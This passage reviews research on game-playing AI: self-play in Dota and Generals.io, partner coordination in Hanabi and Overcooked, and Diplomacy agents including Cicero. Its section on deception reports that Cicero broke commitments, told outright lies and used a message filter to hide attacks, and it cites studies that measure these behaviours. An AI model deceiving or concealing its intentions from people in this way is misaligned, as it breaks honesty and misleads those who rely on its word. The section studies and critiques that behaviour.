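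The network started with random parameters. It played 80% of its games against its latest version and 20% against older ones, again to stop it from forgetting. There were no human games to imitate, but its developers put their own knowledge of Dota into the training:

- The reward for winning was 5 points, but the program also earned points for smaller gains, such as 0.006 for each unit of gold, and lost a point when a hero died. Each hero's reward was reduced by the opposing team's average, which kept the contest zero-sum.
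- Fixed scripts bought items and chose which abilities to improve.
- Training games varied the heroes, their starting strength and their items. The variation in items drew on what people usually buy, and this was the only use of data from human games.
- The program could play only 17 of the game's 117 heroes, and the developers removed several items that let a player control extra units.

OpenAI Five's five recorded defeats in major matches all came in August 2018. One was a match in which the audience chose the heroes, two were against Team Secret, a professional team, and two were at The International, the game's world championship. At this stage it relied on large early fights and could not recover if it fell behind. It won all 12 of its major matches from October onwards. The last two, in April 2019, were against OG, the reigning world champions.

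Berner and colleagues then opened the program to the public for four days to see whether unusual play could beat it consistently. It won 7,215 of 7,257 games, or 99.4%. Human teams abandoned 3,140 of the games it won, but its win rate was still 99.0% with those games excluded. The 42 losses came from 29 of the 3,193 teams, so a few teams won more than once. Czarnecki and colleagues cite the exploits that people found in OpenAI Five as a sign that training can leave weaknesses even in strong programs. OpenAI Five lost much less often than KataGo did against its adversary, but nobody appears to have trained a program specifically to beat OpenAI Five.

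The rules changed during the ten months of training because Dota's publisher releases patches with new items, abilities and map features. The developers carried the policy over to new versions with a method they called surgery. When a patch required new inputs, they enlarged the network and set the new connections to zero, so that at first it behaved exactly as before. Where possible, they introduced a new feature into a few training games and gradually increased the share to 100%. They performed more than 20 surgeries and moved to the game version used against OG only eight days before the match.

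The old policy usually played well enough under a new patch to continue learning, so with more self-play it transferred across moderate rule changes. But surgery produced a weaker player than retraining did. Berner and colleagues trained a new network from scratch on the final version in two months, using about a fifth of the computation, and it won more than 98% of games against the repeatedly modified original.

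### What the human games supplied

Vinyals and colleagues wanted human games for two reasons. The games can help a program discover strategies it would never find by chance, and they can prepare it for the strategies people use.

The paper explains the first problem with the example of a policy that has learned to fight with ground units. Its results get worse if it builds flying units and uses them badly, and it is very unlikely to stumble on the thousands of correct steps needed to use them well. The ablations support this. A program that loses to the easiest built-in opponent has not learned the basics, so unfamiliar human strategies can't be the main reason for its low rating. Starting from the imitation network was not enough either. Reinforcement learning added 464 points to imitation with the penalty but only 84 without it, presumably because the policy soon lost the variety it had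 learned from people.

The evidence for the second benefit is weaker because many of the test opponents in these experiments had also started from human games. A higher rating could therefore come from better exploration or from practice against similar strategies, and the experiments do not separate the two.

OpenAI Five had the same needs but met them without human games. Early versions learned that Roshan, a powerful creature on the map, always killed them, and they kept avoiding it even when they were strong enough to win. Berner and colleagues solved this by randomly lowering Roshan's health in training, which made it easier for the program to discover that it could win the fight. The rewards for gold and kills gave the program feedback long before it could win a game. Random heroes and items prepared it for opponents who played differently from itself. Human games were therefore not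 essential in Dota, but human knowledge of the game still provided much of the help that they would have given.

### Can self-play learn such games from scratch?

In a 2026 interview, published by The Transcript Desk as *A Single Number Doesn’t Make Sense Anymore*, Noam Brown said that dropping human games had worked very well for AlphaZero, but that the same approach in StarCraft "didn't work out very well". He thought the number of possible actions was the likely reason. He added that enough reinforcement learning with a large enough network could work in principle, but that it had not proved practical.

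The rating of 149 supports his account of what happened, but it came from a short experiment. Its ten billion steps would take about two days at the speed of AlphaStar's full 44-day run. OpenAI's retrained Dota network processed well over a trillion steps. Steps differ between the two games, but the gap is large enough to leave open whether learning StarCraft from scratch would have worked with much more training.

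OpenAI Five shows that a system can learn a complicated real-time game without human games to imitate, though its shaped rewards gave it another form of human guidance. When Berner and colleagues rewarded only wins and losses in a small run, the system learned much more slowly, but it eventually beat a hand-written program consistently.

A stronger counterexample comes from Generals.io, an online strategy game in which two players expand their armies across a grid and try to capture each other's base. As in StarCraft, each player sees only the area near their own territory. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent that started from random play and played only against the latest version of itself. It used no human games, and its only reward was the result of the game. Training took seven days on four GPUs.

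Their agent still needed help with exploration. A random player almost never captures a base at least 17 steps away, so it gets hardly any wins to learn from. Straka and colleagues began with bases two to six steps apart and increased the distance in stages. They also averaged the network's parameters over roughly the last thousand updates and used the averaged network against people. After the early part of training, it was on average 65 Elo points stronger than the latest version. Straka and colleagues suspect that it retains ways of handling opponents that the latest version no longer meets. The equilibrium theorem applies to averaging strategies, not parameters, but averaging parameters may bring a similar benefit.

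The agent finished first in all ten weekly rankings during a two-month test and won 82% of its 1,069 rated games against people. It also won 189 of 256 games against Mithraaaa, whom the game's community regards as its best player ever. Those 256 games are a better test of exploitability than AlphaStar's anonymous games, because one very strong player had hundreds of chances to find a weakness. A trained adversary might still find one, as one did against KataGo.

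An earlier Generals.io agent imitated expert games, used shaped rewards and trained in a small population, but reached only the top 25. The new agent won 22 of the 23 games between them and lost the other because of a connection failure. It also had a different network and a far faster simulator, so this result does not show that human data was harmful.

Brown's explanation fits all three games. Generals.io has at most 4,761 actions at each step, Dota has tens of thousands, and StarCraft has about 10²⁶. But the games also differ in their rules, rewards and amount of training, so the number of actions may not be the deciding factor. A long StarCraft run without human games, but with easier starting positions or shaped rewards, would test the explanation better.

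## Hanabi and Overcooked, where self-trained partners fail with strangers

A mistake by the other player usually helps the agent in StarCraft, Dota and Generals.io, but hurts it in a cooperative game. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with two tiny games. In the competitive one, the agent makes the move that guarantees it at least 3 points, and it gets 7 when the opponent blunders. In the cooperative one, both players receive the same score, so the agent makes the move that leads to 8 points if its partner replies well. When the partner blunders, they each get 1 point, the worst possible result.

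Two partners can fail together even if neither makes a mistake, like the drivers from separate training runs who learned to keep to different sides of the road. A cooperative game may have many equally good solutions, each of which works only if both partners choose it. A convention is an arbitrary agreement on one of them. Self-play produces conventions easily because the same policy plays both partners, but nothing in training tests whether anyone else would understand them.

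Most research on this problem uses Hanabi, a card game, and Overcooked, a cooking video game. Both have fixed rules, an exact simulator and a computed score, so they are good for studying what happens when only the partner changes.

### The lever game

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers without communicating. If they choose the same lever, they earn 1 point for any of nine levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Otherwise, they earn nothing.

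Self-play quickly settles on a lever that pays 1. But the nine 1-point levers are interchangeable, so separate training runs usually settle on different ones. Two agents from different runs choose the same lever one time in nine, earning 0.11 on average. They would have earned 0.9 if both had chosen the tenth lever, but successful self-play never chooses it because every other lever pays more when an agent is paired with a copy of itself.

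Other-Play, the remedy that Hu and colleagues propose, changes what training maximises. Self-play maximises *J*(π¹, π²), the expected score when policies π¹ and π² play together. Other-Play maximises the average of *J*(π¹, φ(π²)) over every relabelling φ that leaves the game unchanged. Here, the relabellings shuffle the nine 1-point levers. If a policy chooses the tenth lever with probability *q*, its expected score with a shuffled copy of itself is

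0.9*q*² + (1 − *q*)²/9,

however it divides the remaining probability among the other levers. This equals 0.11 when *q* is 0 and 0.9 when *q* is 1, and no value in between does better than 0.9. In the experiment, separately trained Other-Play agents did coordinate on the tenth lever, while self-play agents earned 1 point with themselves and failed with each other.

The method assumes that both partners reason this way and that the levers have no other distinguishing marks. People often coordinate through shared background knowledge, which Other-Play lacks. For example, two friends who lose each other in New York might both go to a famous landmark.

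### Cross-play in Hanabi

In Hanabi, players work together to build five coloured stacks of cards, each running from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25 points. They can see their partner's cards but not their own. On each turn, a player plays a card, spends one of eight shared tokens on a hint, or discards a card to recover a token. A hint identifies every card of one colour or rank in the partner's hand. The third wrongly played card ends the game. Because hints are scarce, good players use them to convey more than their literal content.

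Cross-play pairs agents from separate training runs, which shows how far their success depends on private conventions. Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with each of four methods and had each pair play 10,000 games. All four methods build on SAD, which was then the strongest reinforcement learning method for Hanabi. Two of them also train the agent to predict whether each card in its own hand is playable.

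| Training method | Average score with itself | Average score in cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with the extra task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The self-play scores are almost identical, so they don't predict the differences in cross-play. One SAD agent hinted a particular colour to tell its partner to discard the first card, while an agent from another run took the same hint to mean it should play the second card.

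*Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2022) explains that the relabellings in Hanabi are the 120 ways of rearranging its five colours. During Other-Play training, each agent sees the colours in its own random order, so "red" can't come to mean "play your newest card". But a convention that treats every colour alike can survive. One Other-Play agent used any colour hint to mean "play your fifth card". *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) extends Other-Play with learned symmetries that go beyond relabelling.

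Hu and colleagues also asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points and lost all three lives in 45% of games with the Other-Play agent, compared with 9.15 points and 85% of games with the self-play agent. The self-play agent had scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in their random starting parameters. So an agent can score well in cross-play and still do much worse with people.

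### Learning from a model of human cooks

In Overcooked, two cooks share a kitchen laid out on a grid. In the version Carroll and colleagues built, the cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, transfer it to a dish and deliver it for 20 points. They can block each other, and the best division of labour depends on the kitchen's layout.

The researchers collected about 16 games between people in each of five kitchens and trained two imitation models for each kitchen, each on half of the games. They trained a reinforcement learning agent with one model as its partner and used the other to stand in for people in simulated tests. They compared this agent with one trained by pure self-play and another trained in a population of three.

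In simulation, both agents trained without human data did well when paired with themselves and much worse with the human stand-in. Sixty people then each played in all five kitchens with one type of agent. The agent trained with the human model scored higher than the other two in three kitchens and roughly matched the better of them in the rest. Its overall advantage over self-play was statistically significant (*p* = 0.01). However, Carroll and colleagues had excluded 41 games because the record was faulty or the participant seemed to be testing the agent rather than cooking. With all the data included, the advantage narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.06).

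In a ring-shaped kitchen, self-play agents usually kept walking in one direction, colliding with people until the people gave way. In another kitchen, the self-play agent used only one of two pots and waited beside it while its partner filled the other. People gradually learned to work around these habits, which the imitation models couldn't do. This may be why the self-play agents did less badly with real people than in simulation.

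The human model may have helped by giving the agent practice with an erratic partner, rather than by playing like a human. It was crude and sometimes got stuck walking into things. Carroll and colleagues thought this explanation unlikely but could not rule it out. If it were true, a sufficiently varied set of artificial partners might help in the same way.

### Varying the partners

In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021), Strouse, McKee and colleagues tested that possibility with a method they called Fictitious Co-Play. They trained 32 agents separately by self-play and saved each one before training, when it earned about half its final reward, and at the end of training. They then froze all 96 versions and trained a new agent to cooperate with them. These partners varied in their conventions because they came from separate runs, and in skill because they were saved at different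 stages.

In their study, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with various agents. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered more soup than teams with agents trained by self-play, in an ordinary population, or with a human model. Participants also preferred it as a partner. The agent needed unskilled partners in training. When Strouse and colleagues trained it only with fully trained partners, deliveries alongside a human stand-in fell from 10.6 to 4.7 a game. Increasing the number of training runs from 32 to 128 made almost no difference.

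This result shows that an agent can learn to cooperate with people without human data. It is weaker evidence that human data would not help. Strouse and colleagues collected only five human games per kitchen, about a third as many as Carroll's team, and used half of them to build the training partner.

*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) describes a method that trains partners to use different conventions. In a test of four agents with 25 people in the ring-shaped kitchen, only this method's agent outscored an expert human partner.

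Training with partners that follow different conventions doesn't prepare an agent for partners with different goals, though. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a person who wants to make tomato soup in a kitchen that also has onions. A Fictitious Co-Play agent had trained with partners that all learned to pursue the same reward, and none of them had this preference. The agent ignored what the person was doing and added onions, producing mixed soups that were worth nothing.

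Training with a population of agents has also worked less well in Hanabi, where Hu and colleagues tried it and did not get high cross-play scores. They noted that the approach would also fail in the lever game. If every member of the population has settled on a 1-point lever, an agent that trains with them never benefits from choosing the tenth lever, and it still has to guess which lever a stranger will choose. Coordination is easier in Overcooked because the agent can watch which way its partner walks and adjust.

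### Varying the kitchens

Carroll's team had suggested that self-play might work better if one agent had to learn many kitchens, since it would need more general habits. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training an agent only with itself, but in kitchens drawn from a generator that can produce about 10¹⁷ of them. Staying out of a partner's way is useful in nearly all of these kitchens, unlike a habit such as walking to the third square from the left, which is useless in most of them.

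Eighty people played with the agents in two of Carroll's kitchens, neither of which the new agent had seen. It still scored higher than a Fictitious Co-Play agent trained in the same kitchen. It scored lower than E3T, a self-play method that makes one partner act partly at random and trains the agent to predict what others will do. However, participants rated the new agent as more adaptable and less frustrating, and it collided with them least often. In 100 other unfamiliar kitchens, with AI partners, Fictitious Co-Play and E3T scored zero.

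With enough variety in its training tasks, a policy trained only with copies of itself could handle a new partner and a new kitchen at the same time. This is strong evidence that self-play can produce good partners.

Training in varied kitchens reduces private conventions but does not remove them. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler task in which two agents must meet at one of two goals. Agents trained by Jha's method coped with new goal positions but did worse with new partners. In the ring-shaped kitchen, agents from separate runs still differed in whether they walked clockwise or anticlockwise.

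Zhang and colleagues therefore combined varied partners with varied kitchens. They trained six agents across generated kitchens, saved early, middle and late versions of each, and trained a new agent with all of them, again across many kitchens. The new agent also had to predict the next state of the game, which it can do well only if it anticipates its partner's move. Removing this task lowered its cross-play scores. Jha's team had earlier tried the same combination with standard networks, but it did not perform well.

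In the human test, 73 people each played with six kinds of agent in one of two kitchens. The combined method had the highest average score in both kitchens, although it had not trained in either. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) also reports good results with 40 people for agents trained with a variety of deliberately poor partners, but these agents generally scored lower with people than with AI partners.

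### Conventions that people teach each other

Many keen Hanabi players on hanab.live learn a published system of conventions. In *The Convention Gap*, Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026) devised a way to measure how much players gain from this kind of implicit communication. Before each play, their method calculates the probability that the card will fail, using only the literal hints and the visible cards. For example, if eight equally likely cards fit the hints and three of them are playable, the probability of failure is 5/8. The convention gap is the average of these probabilities minus the actual failure rate.

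The gap was 26.2 percentage points when people played with each other and 16.4 when they played with AI partners. The AI games came from an older study that used three hand-written programs. People took similar risks with all three, playing cards with a predicted failure rate of 38–41%. But they actually failed 34.4% of the time with a program that chose hints without considering how a person would interpret them, and as little as 14.4% with a program that considered this. Two people made more than half of these plays, but the contrast also appeared when Fukushima and colleagues compared the same person's results with different partners.

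Off-belief learning, a method from 2021, is designed to give hints reliable meanings without human data. At the first level, the agent interprets every past action as if a random player had chosen it, so a hint conveys only its literal content. At the second level, the agent assumes that a first-level agent chose the past actions, and so on. Every training run therefore builds meanings from the same starting point, which leaves much less room for arbitrary conventions.

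Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, found that the convention gap rises from 1.6 points at level 1 to 21.7 at level 5. On the conventions that people and agents share, people were not significantly closer to level 5 than to level 2. Much of the remaining difference comes from hints about one card that tell the partner to play another. When a card was played after an indirect colour hint of this kind, the gap was 61 points for people and 14 for level-5 agents, which also made such plays much less often. Level-5 agents still scored higher with themselves than the average human pair did, 24.16 against 18.52, so they are skilled but lack some of the rules that this community has agreed on.

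### Can diversity replace human data?

Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) made the most direct comparison in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*. They built artificial Hanabi partners that imitate people from hanab.live, using 101,096 two-player games and 46,525 three-player games. With imitation alone, two copies of the same two-player model lost all their lives in 11% to 18% of games. The researchers therefore continued training with human-regularised self-play, which penalises agents for moving away from a model of human behaviour. This reduced such losses to 0.1% of games or less while keeping the agents' moves close to human ones.

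Entrants to the challenge may use only 1,858 two-player and 1,221 three-player human games. The table shows average scores with the human-like partners. A team that loses all three lives scores zero.

| Method | Human games used | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training with a human model | full collection | 22.59 | 18.80 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | none | 21.04 | not tested |
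| Training with a human model | small set | 19.41 | 11.89 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | none | 14.01 | 11.55 |
| Other-Play | none | 13.91 | 12.87 |
| Human-regularised self-play | small set | 12.76 | 14.03 |
| Self-play | none | 10.16 | 6.34 |
| Imitation | small set | 2.12 | 3.31 |

When only a small set of human games was available, the best two-player method used no human data, but with the full collection, a method that used human data scored highest. The test favours this top agent because its human model learned from the same games as the partners it met. Still, Fictitious Co-Play scored more than eight points lower, despite training with 144 different partners. Off-belief learning came much closer, but it controls what hints can mean rather than providing a variety of training partners.

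Dizdarević and colleagues also tried explaining the human conventions to DeepSeek-R1, a language model from early 2025. Without special training, it averaged 5.43 points in two-player games. Adding a description of the conventions to its instructions raised the average to 9.91.

In Hanabi, training with diverse partners but no human data does not yet match training on a large human dataset. It may in Overcooked, where Fictitious Co-Play beat an agent trained with a human model, but that model was based on very few games. The 2026 test by Zhang and colleagues included no agent trained on human data, so it doesn't allow this comparison. The Hanabi challenge also didn't include live human partners.

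An earlier Hanabi study, *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022), did use live partners. Two kinds of agent trained with human data played with strangers, as did human experts who had each played for more than 500 hours. Both kinds of agent scored higher overall than the experts. The experts were clearly ahead only when their partners were also experts, although the number of games in each group was small.

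## Diplomacy and the need for a model of human players

Partners in Hanabi and Overcooked share a score, so each wants the other to do well. In Diplomacy, a seven-player board game, players need one another's help but cannot all win. Like chess, the game has fixed rules, an exact simulator and a computed score. Self-play with no data from human games was enough to beat top players in a two-player version. In the full game, an agent trained the same way scored slightly below average among people. The agents that did well also learned from human games.

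### Why no strategy is safe at every table

Each player controls a European power on a map of 75 locations, 34 of which are supply centres. Players start with three or four centres and the same number of units, and anyone who holds 18 centres wins. Each turn, all players write their orders in secret and reveal them together. A unit can stay put, move to a neighbouring location, help an army cross water or support another unit, including another player's. Equal forces block each other, so a player who gets no support from others makes little progress.

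In the full game, players negotiate in private before each turn, and their promises are not binding. In the "no-press" version, they send no messages and can signal their intentions only through their moves.

If a game ends in a draw, a common scoring rule squares each player's number of centres and divides by the sum of all the squares. With a final count of 10, 8, 6, 5, 3, 2 and 0, the leader gets 100/238, or 42%. Seven equally good players average one seventh each, or 14.3%.

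These scores always add up to 100%, so the game is zero-sum, but a minimax strategy is of little use. The worst case for any player is that the other six attack together, and no strategy guarantees much against that. Players do better by finding allies, and how best to do that depends on who the other players are.

Self-play from scratch produced a superhuman program for six-player poker, so the number of players does not fully explain why self-play struggles in Diplomacy. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) suggests that self-play may have worked in poker because poker offers few opportunities to cooperate.

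### An outsider among copies

*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes DORA, an agent trained at Facebook's AI laboratory. A player in Diplomacy often has more than 10²⁰ possible actions in a turn, far too many to examine. DORA therefore uses one network to propose a short list of actions for each player, and adds variations that change the orders of a few neighbouring units. It then searches for an approximate equilibrium among these candidates, using a second network to evaluate the positions they lead to. Both networks learn from the results of this search during self-play, as in AlphaZero.

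In the two-player version, France against Austria, DORA played 26 games against top human players, who could practise against it first. It took 87% of the points, or 78% after a correction for luck. DORA was superhuman but, like KataGo, still easy to exploit. When the researchers trained opponents specifically to beat it, the best of them won 86% of games against its strongest form.

The seven-player tests put one agent against six copies of another. SearchBot, one of the agents tested, is an earlier program that learned from human games and also searches for an equilibrium one turn ahead. The "human-start" agent learned values by DORA's method, but it began from networks trained on human games and kept using the human-trained network to choose its candidate actions during self-play.

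| Lone agent | Six opponents | Lone agent's average score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a second run | 7.5% |
| DORA from a second run | DORA | 3.2% |
| Human-start agent | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| SearchBot | Human-start agent | 0.5% |
| Human-start agent | DORA | 3.2% |
| DORA | Human-start agent | 2.2% |

SearchBot scored almost nothing among six copies of DORA, so DORA was not simply a weak player. DORA, in turn, scored below an equal share among six SearchBots. Bakhtin and colleagues concluded that the two programs had probably reached different equilibria, each of which works well only when most of the players follow it. For example, two allies can agree on which of them attacks and which supports. Either arrangement works, but supporting a move that the ally never makes achieves nothing. The lever game poses the same problem,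 which also explains why two DORAs from separate runs did badly when one played among copies of the other.

An outnumbered agent can still do well, as the 36.3% in the table shows. The human-start agent found an equilibrium that worked against SearchBot, but the agent also failed among DORAs.

Noam Brown, who worked on these agents, first looked for an unbeatable policy, as he had in poker. He explained to Latent Space why that failed by saying it makes no sense to keep speaking English if everyone else at the table is speaking French.

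### Paying a price for unusual moves

Starting from human games does not keep an agent close to human play. In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) checked how often an agent's preferred order for a unit matched the order a person had given. DORA matched 29.1% of the time, and the agent that started from human games matched only 37.8% of the time.

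Their remedy was to charge the agent for departing from human play throughout its search. Each player *i* maximises

*u*ᵢ(π) − λ *D*(π ‖ τ).

Here *u*ᵢ(π) is the expected score of policy π, given what the other players do. The anchor policy τ is a network trained to imitate people. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum over all actions *a* of π(*a*) log[π(*a*)/τ(*a*)]. It is zero when the two policies are identical and becomes large when π favours actions that people hardly ever choose. The weight λ sets the price of being different. If *Q*(*a*) is the expected score of action *a*, the best policy gives each action a probability proportional to

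τ(*a*) exp(*Q*(*a*)/λ).

Suppose a player has three possible actions. People choose A 80% of the time, B 18% and C 2%, and the expected scores are 0.20, 0.30 and 0.32.

| Weight λ | A | B | C | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.320 |
| 0.03 | 12% | 73% | 16% | 0.292 |
| 10 | 80% | 18% | 2% | 0.221 |

With a weight of zero, the agent always plays C, which is best by a tiny margin, though almost nobody would expect it. With a very large weight, it copies people, including their habit of choosing the worst of the three actions. With the moderate weight, it mostly plays B, a good move that people sometimes make. At that weight, the policy in the table is worth 0.292 minus a penalty of 0.034, or 0.258. Copying people would be worth 0.220, and always playing C 0.203.

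The example holds the expected scores fixed, but in Diplomacy they depend on what the other players do. The search applies the same formula to every player, so it also predicts that the others will make moves a human might make. If C scores 0.32 only when a neighbour provides support that no human player would think of, its predicted score falls.

Jacob and colleagues tested the method against six copies of the imitation policy. With λ at 0.1, the agent predicted human moves about as accurately as pure imitation and scored 1.4 times as much. With λ at 0.001, it beat search without a penalty by about 5% in score and 6% in accuracy. The penalty's benefit is less clear in a mixed pool of eight programs, where the agent averaged 32.9%, compared with 31.3% for the best agent that searched without a penalty.

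The penalty has a drawback in two-player zero-sum games. Jacob and colleagues proved only that the method comes within a certain distance of equilibrium in these games, and the distance they could guarantee grows with λ. This trade-off may be worthwhile for a player who has to cooperate, but not for somebody trying to build an unexploitable poker program.

### The no-press tournament

In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) then applied the penalty during self-play training as well as in the search, producing two agents, both named Diplodocus. This method, human-regularised self-play, was later used to build the human-like Hanabi partners. AlphaStar's training had a similar penalty, but mainly to help it explore.

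Diplodocus models players as differing in how closely they follow human habits, so it draws a weight for each player from a range instead of using a single value. It usually chooses its own move with the smallest weight in the range. This lets it depart further from human habits to find the best response, while still predicting fairly human behaviour from others.

The researchers then held a 200-game tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Every game had six people and one program. The people knew that a program was playing, but not which player it was. Each of four programs played 50 games:

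| Program | Training | Average score | Rank among 43 regular players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | self-play with a stronger human penalty | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | self-play with a weaker human penalty | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | best response to six imitation policies | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | self-play without human games | 13% | 32 |

The ranks use Elo ratings and include everyone who played at least five games. DORA's 13% is just under an equal share, so it was a mediocre player against humans. It did far better in the two-player game.

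Most of the improvement over DORA comes from knowing how people play. BRBot learned to exploit an imitation of human players, much as the Overcooked agent trained with a human model did, and scored ten points more than DORA. Diplodocus, which used human-regularised self-play, scored another three or four points higher. Since each average has a standard error of about four points, Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that the tournament does not clearly separate Diplodocus from BRBot, or prove that Diplodocus is better than the best human players.

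Other evidence, however, favours Diplodocus. Its two versions scored 28% and 29% in a pool of programs, while BRBot scored 18%. Three expert players also reviewed tournament games without knowing which program was which, and all three chose a Diplodocus agent as the strongest and the one they would most like to cooperate with. The researchers' explanation is that a best response to an imitation model learns to rely on blunders that real people seldom make. Self-play that stays close to human behaviour gives the agent practice against stronger players who still have recognisable habits.

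### How Cicero connected words to moves

Cicero, which Meta announced in November 2022, plays the full game of Diplomacy, including negotiation. It had to learn language from people, because agents that invent their own way of communicating would have no reason to arrive at English. The team further trained a 2.7-billion-parameter language model on messages from 40,408 human games.

A model that only imitates messages has no strategy of its own. Bakhtin and colleagues therefore trained it to write from an "intent", a set of planned actions for the sender and the recipient. They first had to add intents to the human messages. For this, they trained another model to predict players' actions from their conversations, using only cases where the players did not appear to be lying about their orders. During play, a planner supplied the intents:

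1. Cicero predicts what every player will do from the board and its conversations. The anchor policy depends on the messages, so a friendly reply makes cooperation more likely in its predictions.
2. It looks for an action that scores well against those predictions, with a small penalty for departing from what a person would do after the same conversation.
3. The language model writes messages that fit this action and an action that would suit both Cicero and the recipient.
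4. Filters remove messages that are nonsensical, contradict the plan or would hurt Cicero's position, for instance by revealing an attack.

Cicero replans whenever it sends or receives a message. In one example, it offers to end a fight with England. If England agrees, Cicero predicts an 85% chance that England will retreat, and withdraws its own forces. If England replies with hostility, Cicero predicts that England will attack, and keeps its defences in place. If England asks it to abandon two important locations, Cicero withdraws a fleet but leaves its armies where they are.

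Expert players judged 93% of Cicero's unfiltered messages consistent with its plan, compared with 76% of those from a language model that was given neither the planned moves nor the board state.

Cicero's planner also learned from self-play, with a penalty for moving away from human behaviour. The copies of Cicero did not talk to each other during training, because simulating the conversations would have taken too much computation. Instead, the team relied on the fact that human moves already reflect the effects of negotiation. Self-play improved the agent's judgement of positions, while its conventions and language came from human games.

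Between August and October 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an online league with five-minute negotiation periods. Its average score was 25.8%, while its 82 opponents averaged 12.4%. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game, and second among the 19 who played at least five. The opponents did not know that a program was playing, and only one said afterwards that they had suspected it. Bakhtin and colleagues thought that the short negotiation periods might have helped to hide Cicero's mistakes.

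### The dispute over deception

Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that controlling the dialogue through the planner made Cicero "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". According to SciTechDaily, Meta made the stronger claim that Cicero would "never intentionally backstab" its allies.

*AI Deception* (2023), a survey by Park and colleagues, disputes this. It gives examples from Meta's own game records in which Cicero made a commitment it never intended to keep, broke agreements and told outright lies. Park said Meta had trained Cicero to win but failed to train it to win honestly. A Meta spokesperson, quoted by FinTech Weekly, answered that Cicero was "purely a research project".

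Cicero could break promises even when its messages were honest. It based messages about the current turn on the action it intended at that moment, but it could change its plan after the next message without having to tell anyone. Its promises about later turns relied on a model of human play, so they might not match anything the planner would choose. The last filter also helped it conceal attacks. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) argues that deception emerged because Cicero pursued a goal in a game that punishes players for revealing hostile plans. The paper classifies Cicero as deceptive based on what the program led people to accept, regardless of what its developers intended.

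Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, measured how often this happened. They ran 24 games in which two to four people played against copies of Cicero, and Cicero won 20. Another program compared the moves that players promised in messages with the moves they made:

| Measure | Cicero towards people | People towards each other |
|---|---|---|
| Messages with a broken commitment | 0.76% | 1.5% |
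| Messages the recipient thought were lies | 14.4% | 7.1% |
| Attempts at persuasion that succeeded | 10.9% | 21.1% |

Cicero apparently broke its word half as often as people did, but people suspected it of lying twice as often as they suspected each other. They knew they were playing against a program, and most could identify it by the end of a game, which may have made them suspicious. They also lied more to Cicero than to each other, marking 3.7% of all their messages as lies to Cicero and 0.6% as lies to people.

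The count of broken commitments is rough, because only about half the cases the detector flagged were real and it missed any false promise of an alliance that did not mention a particular move. The count still casts doubt on the idea that Cicero won mainly by deceiving people, but it does not contradict the individual cases that Park and colleagues found. Those cases are hard to reconcile with Meta's claim that Cicero never intentionally betrayed an ally.

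Cicero's tactics seem to have mattered more than its conversation. To measure persuasion, Wongkamjan and colleagues asked people for their planned orders before negotiations began, then checked whether they later adopted a suggested move. Jonathan May, a team member, said in USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024) that Cicero can choose the right moves but "struggles to be really convincing or duplicitous".

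In 180 games among copies of Cicero, the most useful form of communication was worth about 0.2 supply centres, while playing France instead of Russia was worth 2.8. That test probably understates the value of talking to people, because copies of Cicero already predict one another's moves in the same way and so have less to settle by talking. Bakhtin and colleagues also noted that Cicero considered only how a message would affect the current turn, not how it might build or damage a relationship over a whole game.

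### General language models at the table

Brown once thought that an agent needed a separate model of the other players, but he told Latent Space that he now thinks sufficiently capable language models learn that other agents have motives without anyone building this in. Such models also learn from human text, which might give them some of the conventions that DORA lacked.

*Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) presents software that lets ordinary language models play the full game of Diplomacy without special training. Larger models played best, and smaller ones played adequately. Cicero, by contrast, needed tens of thousands of human games to learn how to negotiate.

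Fine-tuning can still help a language model choose moves. *DipLLM* (2025) describes a model fine-tuned for the no-press game. It averaged 23.0% against a pool of earlier agents, in games where it played one power and copies of a single opponent played the other six. The pool included Cicero, but no agent used equilibrium search in this comparison, so Cicero played without an important part of its planner.

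Researchers have also used Diplomacy to study negotiation and planning separately. *SPIN-Bench* (2025) starts with a basic test in which models must take territory from passive neutral powers and cannot negotiate, then moves to games with two to five competing agents. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) uses Cicero's reward model to flag proposals that are likely to be deceptive.

Nobody appears to have tested the 2025 or 2026 language models in a Diplomacy tournament against people, as Diplodocus and Cicero were. Good results against other programs are weak evidence of how the models would do against people, since DORA also excelled when the other players were copies of itself.

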